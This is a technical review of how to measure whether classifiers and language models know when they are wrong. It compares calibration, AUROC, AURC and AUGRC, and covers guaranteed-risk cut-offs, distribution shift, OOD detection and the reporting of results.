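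Part of Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's case for calibration is that it tells users how likely an answer is to be right, and that part is sound. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a drug dose and sees one answer with a stated confidence of 95%. If answers like this are right only 60% of the time, the number is misleading, and it doesn't help her that the model would have been even more confident about some other question. AUROC can't reveal this problem, because it stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences equally. For this reason, they call ranking "less interpretable and less useful for deployment" than calibration.

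Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also claim that calibration flags errors. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, they prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because "its 10% errors are flagged" and can be told apart from its right answers. But the constant model described earlier, which gives every answer the same confidence, is also calibrated, and its confidence doesn't distinguish errors from right answers. They use a similar example when they define calibration, a model whose confidence is always 0.7. Later they call a model that hedges on every answer a calibration failure, but by their own definition it may be calibrated, since the hedge may match the model's accuracy.

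They are describing discrimination in that passage, and some of the other uses they list depend on it too. Researchers who choose training examples by confidence often take the least confident ones, so only the order matters. An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence falls below 0.8 does need calibrated numbers, unless someone has tuned the cut-off for that model. So the proposal to report calibration is sensible, but a developer couldn't use a calibration column to tell which model flags its errors.

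### Choosing a cut-off without calibrated scores

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a developer can set the cut-off on validation data even if the scores aren't calibrated. The developer needs labels to set a limit on the error rate, but can apply a rule such as "refer 20% of cases" just by sorting the scores.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that for a choice between two actions, the best rule that uses only the score is to recalibrate it and apply the threshold implied by the costs of errors. Moving the threshold on the uncalibrated score does equally well, provided that accuracy never falls as the score rises. In their analysis, finding where to move it requires the calibration curve, which gives the actual accuracy at each score, so neither method saves any labelling. After recalibrating once, the developer can change the costs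 freely, while a threshold on the uncalibrated score has to be found again for each new set of costs.

A cut-off that looks safe on validation data may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this in a method called selection with guaranteed risk. The developer chooses a maximum error rate *r* for accepted answers and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The method sorts *m* labelled examples by score and tries the middle score as a cut-off. If it accepts *n* examples, of which *e* are errors, it finds the error rate *b* that solves

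Σ (from *j* = 0 to *e*) C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ / *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* examples from *n*, and *k* is the number of cut-offs the method will try, log₂ *m* rounded up. The left side is the chance of seeing *e* or fewer errors if the true rate were *b*, so a true rate above *b* would make such a good result very unlikely. If *b* is below *r*, the method tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the range each time.

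For instance, 1,024 examples allow ten cut-offs, so with δ = 0.05 each gets a probability of 0.005. If one cut-off accepts 600 examples with no errors, *b* is about 0.9%. With three errors, an observed rate of 0.5%, *b* would be about 1.8%. The guarantee requires this gap between the observed rate and the bound, but the gap shrinks with more labelled data.

The method's guarantee holds for any score, but a score that ranks badly reduces coverage. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 images for choosing the cut-off and δ = 0.001 (99.9% certainty), the system accepted 85% of new images with 1.5% errors under an error limit of 2%, and 96% with 4.9% errors under a limit of 5%. The bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv list look too tight, though. For a limit of 1%, about 31 of the 3,900 accepted selection images were errors, which gives a bound of about 1.5% under their formula, not the 0.99% they list.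 Their cut-offs did stay within the limits on new images, but the certainty of the guarantee seems to have been well below 99.9%.

### What happens when the inputs change

The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose that 90% of the accepted scans in a hospital's validation set come from outpatients, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% come from the emergency department, with an error rate of 8%. The overall error rate is 1.7%. If another hospital uses the same model, score and cut-off, but half of its accepted scans are emergencies, the rate there is 4.5%.

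When Jaeger and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the guarantees with the largest δ failed first, so a developer who expects a mild shift can get some protection by choosing a smaller δ, but this lowers coverage. Rabanser and Papernot found that a shift can also damage the ranking, which changing the cut-off can't repair. As the corruption of CIFAR-10 images got worse, the accuracy of accepted answers fell further below what the best possible ordering would give. Tissue slides from a new hospital also widened this gap.

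If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, weighting each validation example by how much more or less common its kind has become can restore a guarantee. In the hospital example, an emergency scan would count five times and an outpatient scan 0.56 times, which gives the correct estimate of 4.5%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026) both build selection methods on such weights. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, though. With 1,000 accepted scans, the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 360 unweighted scans, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger validation samples. Reweighting also assumes that the chance of an error on a given input hasn't changed, and it can't cover a new class, because the validation data contains no examples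 of it.

Ordinary calibration is no safer than a fixed cut-off here. Rabanser and Papernot note that a shift typically degrades calibration along with ranking. But a score calibrated separately on outpatients and on emergencies would stay calibrated if their proportions changed. If the hospital accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the expected error rate on accepted scans would be at most 5% for any mix of the two groups. Neither overall calibration nor a cut-off tuned to one mix guarantees this.

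### When recalibration improves the ranking

Calibration within groups can also help to catch errors. Suppose a model handles two groups of inputs and is overconfident on only one of them:

| Group | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Original confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones make 187,500 pairs. The original scores rank group B above group A. They correctly order the 300 × 50 = 15,000 pairs with a right answer from B and a wrong one from A, but misorder the 450 × 200 = 90,000 pairs with a right answer from A and a wrong one from B. The other 82,500 pairs are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (15,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.30, worse than chance. Correcting group B's score to 0.60 ranks it below group A, which reverses the order of the untied pairs and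 raises the AUROC to (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.70.

All of the gain comes from comparisons between the groups. Within each group, every answer still has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 before and after the correction. If the model had been equally accurate on both groups, no correction could have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

A recalibration method that never reverses the order of two scores can't make this correction, because it can't move group B's scores below group A's. At best, it can give both groups a confidence of 0.75, their average accuracy, which makes the model calibrated overall but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. A developer who then checked the two groups separately would find the model underconfident on A and overconfident on B.

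The same correction can also reduce the harm from errors and referrals, but only if it changes which answers the system accepts. If an undetected error is ten times as bad as a referral, the cut-off is 0.9, and the original scores lead the system to accept all of group B. Each accepted answer there has an expected harm of 0.4 of an error, against 0.1 for a referral, so the miscalibration adds harm equivalent to 150 errors. If an error is only twice as bad as a referral, the cut-off is 0.5. The system should then accept group B whether its confidence is 0.95 or 0.60, so the miscalibration does no harm. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the more general point that forecasts need good calibration where the preferred action changes.

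A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history. If few patients have that history, this miscalibration barely changes the overall calibration error. For language models, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) suggests using topics such as biology and medicine as groups, so that the predicted chance of error would be right on average within medical questions.

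Multicalibration and failure detection are closely linked. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove that a second model can predict a first model's losses better than the first model's own confidence does if and only if the first model is miscalibrated on some group. In their experiments, second models tended to gain more where the multicalibration error was larger. A developer can therefore check for such groups by training a small model to predict the classifier's errors. If the small model does better than the classifier's own confidence, that confidence needs correcting on some group. If it does no better, the confidence already captures everything this kind of model can find, although a more powerful one might find more.

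The theoretical case for using calibration as a stand-in is strongest when a model is calibrated within each of many groups, a property called multicalibration. If the collection of groups is rich enough, the model must also rank its answers about as well as the available information allows. But an ordinary ECE doesn't measure this property, and achieving it takes more data. With 20 labelled examples from a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is 11 percentage points, so correcting many small groups could add as much noise as it removes. On language tasks, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that multicalibration led to better decisions than ordinary recalibration and required fewer resources than fine-tuning the model.

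Temperature scaling can also help simply by reducing rounding error. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which turns different scores into ties. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened in 82% of cases at the usual 32-bit precision, and AUROC was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% at 64-bit precision. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax reduces the rounding. A developer who saw AUROC jump after temperature scaling might credit better calibration, even though using higher precision would have had the same effect.

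For choosing between trained networks, low calibration error is at best a rough guide to how well they rank their answers. In the earlier ImageNet comparison, lower calibration error had a fairly strong link with better ranking among ResNets, but went with worse ranking among XCiTs. Galil and colleagues also report that larger, more accurate DLA networks rank their answers better but are worse calibrated. An engineer who has labelled test images to measure ECE can compute AUROC from the same images, so there is little reason to use ECE as a proxy.

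### A test on early-exit networks

The difference matters in practice for early-exit networks, which have extra classifiers at intermediate layers and stop computing as soon as one of them is confident enough. This saves time on easy images. Several research groups have tried to improve these networks by calibrating the intermediate classifiers, assuming that better calibration leads to better decisions about when to stop.

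Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration*, tested this assumption by deliberately damaging the calibration of a trained network. They calibrated each intermediate classifier with its own temperature, then multiplied all the temperatures by 3 to make an underconfident version and by 0.3 to make an overconfident one. The overconfident version had much higher calibration errors but was more accurate than the calibrated version for the same amount of computation. Two other calibration methods gave similar results on CIFAR-100, with the overconfident networks slightly ahead.

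In a second experiment, Kubaty and colleagues changed each classifier's confidence scores with a formula that preserves their order. With 100 classes, one version lowers a confidence of 0.9 to below 0.4 and another raises it to about 0.99. Both versions made calibration far worse, but the trade-off between accuracy and computation barely changed. This result was almost inevitable, because they chose each threshold so that a set share of images would stop at each classifier, which means only the order of the scores can matter. Using a fixed threshold of 0.8 at every classifier would have produced large changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Jaeger and colleagues' point about tuned cut-offs than for the claim that calibration never matters for early exits.

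Kubaty and colleagues instead propose a variant of the AUROC for errors. Ordinary failure detection would give low confidence to every wrong answer, which would make the network continue. But if all the later classifiers would also get the image wrong, continuing only wastes computation. Their score therefore counts stopping as correct when the current answer is right or when no later classifier would be right. It was highest for the overconfident network in the first experiment and identical for all three versions in the second, matching the performance both times. These comparisons cover only a few versions of one network design, so they are good evidence that calibration error can mislead engineers but weaker evidence that the new score will predict performance in general.

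### How many inputs are unfamiliar?

Whether OOD detection can stand in for failure detection depends largely on where the failures come from. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of inputs from known classes wrong, along with every input from an unknown class. A perfect OOD detector removes all the inputs from unknown classes and nothing else, so the errors on known classes remain.

| Share from unknown classes | Failures on unknown classes | Failures on familiar inputs | Share of failures removed |
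|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 83% |

If *u* is the share of inputs from unknown classes and *e* is the error rate on familiar ones, the detector removes a share of

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*)

of all failures. This reaches one half when *u* is *e* / (1 + *e*), or about 4.8% in this example.

In this example, if 1% of inputs are OOD, a failure detector that caught just over a fifth of the errors on familiar inputs would remove more failures than the perfect OOD detector. If 20% are OOD, even a perfect detector of familiar errors would remove only 17% of failures, so a developer would be right to work on OOD detection first. A chest X-ray system in one hospital is probably closer to the first case, and a phone app that identifies plants from whatever people photograph may be closer to the second.

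OOD detection matters more when the classifier is more accurate. If the error rate on familiar inputs falls from 5% to 1%, a perfect OOD detector removes about half of all failures even when only 1% of inputs come from unknown classes. OOD detection may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for failure detection when a very accurate model is used in an open setting. In every row of the table, though, the error rate among the remaining inputs is still 5%, so a hospital that needs a rate of 1% can't reach it even with a perfect OOD detector.

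The calculation also assumes that the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. If only their appearance has changed, as in the brightened photographs described earlier, the detector also rejects many correct answers. Jaeger and colleagues found that OOD methods had the most consistent advantage on new classes that look very different from the training images, and that this advantage mostly disappeared on new classes that look similar to them.

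Benchmarks often contain as many OOD images as familiar ones, or more, so they resemble the last row of the table far more than the first. A developer can estimate the real share of OOD inputs by labelling a random sample of incoming inputs. If 1% come from unknown classes, a sample of 300 will contain about three such inputs and about 15 errors on familiar inputs, which is enough to see which problem is larger.

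## How should the ability to catch errors be measured?

The right measure depends on whether someone is choosing a confidence score or a whole system. A system whose score catches a smaller share of errors can still let fewer through if its model makes fewer errors.

Suppose systems P and Q each process 1,000 inputs and refer the 200 with the lowest confidence to a person:

| | System P | System Q |
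|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 80 (80%) | 24 (60%) |
| Errors let through | 20 | 16 |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Right answers referred | 120 | 176 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| AURC | 0.033 | 0.022 |

The last two rows treat all accepted answers as tied with each other, and all referred answers as tied below them.

P catches a larger share of its errors than Q does and has a better AUROC, but it lets through 20 errors, while Q lets through 16. The share caught and the AUROC measure how well a score identifies its own model's errors, whereas the number of errors let through, the selective risk and the AURC reflect how many mistakes users will face.

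A hospital that can review 200 cases either way should choose Q. A researcher who works on confidence scores may be more interested in P, because if P's scoring method also caught 80% of Q's errors, it would miss only eight. But Q's errors may be harder to spot, so the researcher would have to test the method on Q's model.

### The dispute over AUROC and AURC

Bernhardt and colleagues measured error detection with AUROC and the share of errors missed when a system accepts 80% of the correct answers. They avoided risk-coverage curves because these also reflect the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network, so it can have a lower (better) curve even if its confidence scores are no better at detecting errors.

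Jaeger and colleagues object that AUROC carries the opposite risk. Some methods change the classifier, for instance by adding dropout or using a different loss, which changes which answers are wrong. Each method is then scored on catching a different set of errors, and a method that makes the classifier worse can gain AUROC if the additional errors are easy to spot. In the ten predictions from the start of this report, three right answers had a confidence of 0.6. If all three became wrong, accuracy would fall from 70% to 40%, but AUROC would rise from 0.62 to 0.92.

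*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that AUROC for detecting errors is not directly comparable between models, because the labels depend on which errors each model makes. Many OOD benchmarks avoid this problem because their labels are the same for every model.

Galil and colleagues defend AUROC with evidence from their 523 ImageNet classifiers. The classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, and the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, so AUROC didn't favour inaccurate models in that collection. It could still favour a less accurate model in a particular comparison, and the evidential methods described earlier did have higher AUROC and lower accuracy.

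Jaeger and colleagues give an example in which AUROC and AURC rank two methods differently. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than softmax averaged over dropout runs, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. Dropout also had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets. Multiplied by 1,000, its AURC was 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10. A single number is enough to rank the systems overall, but the CIFAR-10 difference is so small that a developer could reasonably pick either.

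Most of the dispute over measures disappears when researchers compare several scores on one trained classifier. The classifier's predictions are then the same for every score, so no score can gain AUROC from extra errors that are easy to detect, and differences in accuracy can't affect AURC. The choice of measure matters most for methods that change the classifier.

### How one confident error can distort AURC

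AURC has a flaw that remains even when the classifier stays the same. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the top two and so on, up to all *n* answers. An error in position *k* enters every rate from there on, so it adds

(1/*n*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*).

When 1,000 answers are ranked by confidence, an error in the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. On a test set of 10,000 images, an error on the most confident image adds 0.00098. The convolutional network that Jaeger and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an AURC of 0.0056, so one wrong label on its most confident image could account for about a sixth of the total.

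Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different average. Unlike selective risk, their generalised risk divides the errors let through by the number of all inputs, which gives 2.0% for P and 1.6% for Q. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this over all levels of coverage, and lower values are better. An error in first place now counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For a model with accuracy *a*,

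AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

It follows that AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. AURC doesn't have this property. Suppose model X answers 20 questions and its errors are in positions 1, 19 and 20, while model Y's errors are in positions 9, 10, 13 and 14:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
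| Model Y | 80% | 0.56 | 0.128 | 0.090 |

X is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but Y has the better AURC because X's most confident answer is wrong.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 when they compared a score from a method called DeepGamblers with the entropy of dropout runs. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and ranking but worse AURC. Much of the difference came from a few of its 446 errors, on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Traub and colleagues also recalculated the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, with 13 scores on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the datasets. The rankings under each measure were stable when they resampled the test images.

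The extra weight on confident errors may or may not be a flaw, depending on the use. A screening system that handles only the 10% of scans with the highest confidence needs those answers to be right, but AUGRC gives them little weight. For such a system, the selective risk at 10% coverage is more useful than either average.

AUGRC alone also can't show whether a model's confidence scores rank its correct predictions above its errors. A model with 90% accuracy and a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of 0.005, the same as a model with 99% accuracy and random confidence scores.

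### Errors with different costs

All these measures count a wrong drug dose and a wrong film title as one error each. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own cost. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a failure would have the worst and the mildest consequences, and human annotators checked a selection. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses the question's cost *L*. Refusing earns 1 point if the question has no definite answer and otherwise loses *C*, usually set to 2. A model should therefore answer an answerable question only if its chance of being right is at least

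(*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*).

With *C* = 2, this is 40% for a cost of 4 and 73% for a cost of 10.

Lei and colleagues then average the points over all levels of coverage and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Among 20 models, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.735 against 0.730, even though it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly (61% against 75%). GPT-5 refused 80% of the questions that called for a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. The main comparison used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, so it tests that decision more than the ranking of answers by confidence. Half of the questions called for a refusal, probably a far larger share than among most users' questions.

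### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A deployed system has to handle OOD inputs as well as errors on familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues propose evaluating both together. The system accepts an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score each reach their own threshold, and an accepted answer counts as a success only if the input is familiar and the answer is right.

Their DS-F1 measure (DS stands for "double scoring") combines two shares:

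precision = successes / all accepted answers

recall = successes / all familiar inputs

DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) for any pair of thresholds.

Recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. With an accuracy of 77.3%, even flawless scores would give a DS-F1 of only 0.87.

The related DS-AURC measure averages the failure rate among accepted answers over every share of familiar inputs that the system might accept. For each share, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest failure rate. The next table shows DS-AURC (times 1,000; lower is better) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. Each row combines softmax confidence with a different OOD score.

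| OOD score | CIFAR-100, similar OOD images | CIFAR-100, very different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax again | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| Energy | 198.0 | 342.0 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |

Adding an OOD score to the softmax score helped most when the OOD images looked very different from the familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues report that using two scores consistently beats using one, but their definitions guarantee that two can't do worse. If the OOD score is useless, its threshold can be set low enough to accept everything, so that only the softmax score affects the result. The calculation also uses the test labels to pick the best thresholds, and those labels aren't available in deployment.

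They therefore also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD images and then testing on handwritten digits. Softmax alone had an F1 score of 24.4, the OOD method ReAct had 24.9, and the two together had 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the combination would have reached 31.9. Choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD image lowered F1 about five times as much as adding the second score raised it.

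The joint measures can rank two networks when each is better at one of the two tasks. The CutMix network described earlier was better than the ordinary one at detecting digits as unfamiliar but worse at ranking its answers on familiar images, and the ordinary network scored better on both joint measures. Li, Sha and colleagues also used the measures to develop a training recipe, SURE+, which combines image mixing, a search for flat minima and weight averaging. With softmax alone on CIFAR-100, SURE+ lowered DS-AURC from 202.4 to 173.5 for similar OOD images and from 367.6 to 314.0 for very different ones. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain came from making fewer errors.

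As with the perfect OOD detector earlier, the results depend heavily on the number of OOD inputs. Suppose a system accepts 700 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 5% of OOD inputs. With 100 OOD inputs, its precision is 93%, but with 10,000 it is 56%. A joint figure also doesn't show whether the failures come from familiar or unfamiliar inputs, so it is most useful alongside separate results for each.

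### Why a system falls short of a perfect ranking

A poor result on any of these measures doesn't show what needs fixing. Rabanser and Papernot compare a model's ranking with a perfect one, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. With a perfect ranking, P and Q would make no errors on accepted inputs at 80% coverage, so P falls short by 2.5 percentage points and Q by 2.0. The excess AURC is this shortfall averaged over all coverage levels.

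They trace the shortfall to five causes:

- Some inputs don't determine the right answer.
- The classifier is too limited to find the best answer.
- The score ranks answers differently from their true chances of being right.
- A finite test set adds random variation.
- Training stopped short of the best solution, or the inputs have changed since.

The part of the shortfall due to ranking is the accuracy among accepted answers if the system had ranked answers by their true chances of being right, minus the actual accuracy. Suppose P has an accuracy of 97.5% at 80% coverage, and ranking by the true chances would raise it to 98.5%. A better score could then recover one point of the shortfall, and the other 1.5 points would require a better classifier or more informative inputs.

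In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, accuracy among accepted answers was lower on CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed on. Larger networks came closer to a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. They acknowledge that the causes interact, because a larger network often both gives better answers and ranks them better.

Their formula for adding up the causes doesn't always hold as written. Suppose every input has a 10% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1". At 10% coverage, the shortfall is 90 points. By their definitions, uncertain inputs account for 10 points, and the limits of the classifier and the ranking account for none. The simpler split used for P avoids this problem but still requires the true class probabilities, which a researcher can only estimate. The earlier test with a second model that predicts errors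 can at least show whether ranking is part of the problem.

### Traps in comparing results

A comparison of two methods by AUROC may not hold for a different mix of inputs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalysed 35 uncertainty methods on one language model's 11,019 answers to questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and other subjects. For one pair of methods, shifting about 13% of the weight between groups of questions was enough that the ranking could reverse by one AUROC point. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, it took about 17%.

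A more common problem is having too few errors to estimate the AUROC precisely. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a cautious rule of thumb for the standard error of an AUROC, 1/(2√*N*), where *N* is the size of the smaller group, which in failure detection is usually the errors. With Q's 40 errors, the rule gives 0.079, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.15 either side of the AUROC of 0.71. Even the difference in errors let through could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals for selective risk overlap, at about 1.6% to 3.8% for P and 1.2% to 3.2% for Q.

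When a test contains few errors, adding more right answers barely makes its AUROC more precise. According to *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), the variance of an AUROC is roughly proportional to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the sizes of the two groups, here errors and right answers. If Q's test had 100 times as many right answers but still only 40 errors, the variance would fall by about 4%. *powerROC* (2025) recommends a test large enough for a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. By the cautious rule, this requires about 384 errors, or 38,400 labelled inputs for a model with 99% accuracy.

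The bootstrap, the usual way to compute an interval, can also fail when errors are rare. It recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the test set. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) examined bootstrap intervals for classifiers on test sets of 50 images. Whenever the interval for accuracy contained the true value far less often than it should, the test set had unbalanced classes. Right and wrong answers are usually just as unbalanced, so an interval based on a handful of errors deserves little trust.

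Labelling only part of a test set may not show which confidence score is best. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared softmax, entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities on ten CIFAR classifiers. The choice of score didn't change a classifier's answers, so comparing accuracy would have needed no labels. Kuboyama's method needed 68% to 91% of the labels to be certain which score had the best AUGRC on 10,000 images. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. A statistical estimate would need fewer labels but couldn't give the same certainty.

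Tied confidence values can also make results misleading, especially with language models that repeat the same few values. If a program leaves tied answers in file order and the file lists right answers first, the constant model with 80% accuracy gets an AURC of 0.02 instead of 0.20. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by averaging over random orders within each tie, but this assumes that a system can accept some tied answers and reject others at random. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) warns that common software makes a similar assumption and gives overly optimistic results when a model states only a few different values. If the deployed system will use a plain threshold, researchers should test only the coverage levels that such a threshold can reach.

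Rounding softmax probabilities to exactly 1 also creates ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the winning logit exceeds the others by about 17. For the vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, 32-bit rounding cut AUROC from 94.90% to 85.85%, and 16-bit rounding cut it to 69.30%. Accuracy stayed at 98.76% throughout.

Rounding can even change which method scores best. Softmax gave the same transformer an AURC (times 1,000) of 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic and 3.48 in 32-bit. The Mahalanobis distance gave 1.48, so a researcher using the 32-bit default would have concluded that it beat softmax. For comparing methods, 64-bit arithmetic is a safer remedy than temperature scaling, which can also reorder answers for reasons unrelated to rounding.

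### What a report should contain

A claim that a model knows when it is wrong needs evidence about both the score and the whole system:

- The report should give the accuracy, the number of errors and the AUROC for those errors on familiar inputs, with a 95% interval.
- It should give the errors let through and the right answers referred at several levels of coverage. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.
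- It should compare the score with softmax confidence on the same trained model, in 64-bit arithmetic, and explain how it handled ties. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) sets a good example by measuring how much a new score adds to simpler ones, in both AUROC and AURC.
- Results on OOD inputs should be separate, with the number and kind of those inputs.
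- If the report recommends a cut-off, it should say which data the developers used to choose it. The test data should not be among them.
- Calibration error belongs in the report if users will see the confidence values or set a cut-off from the costs of errors, but it can't replace any of the other figures.
- Where some errors do much more harm than others, the report should count them separately. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful by itself, because AUROC doesn't reflect the costs of errors.

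The report on system Q would focus on its accuracy of 96% and its error rate of 2.0% among accepted answers when 200 of 1,000 inputs are referred. It would also include that Q caught 24 of its 40 errors, or 60%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%. Readers could then see that Q is accurate but misses a large share of its own errors.
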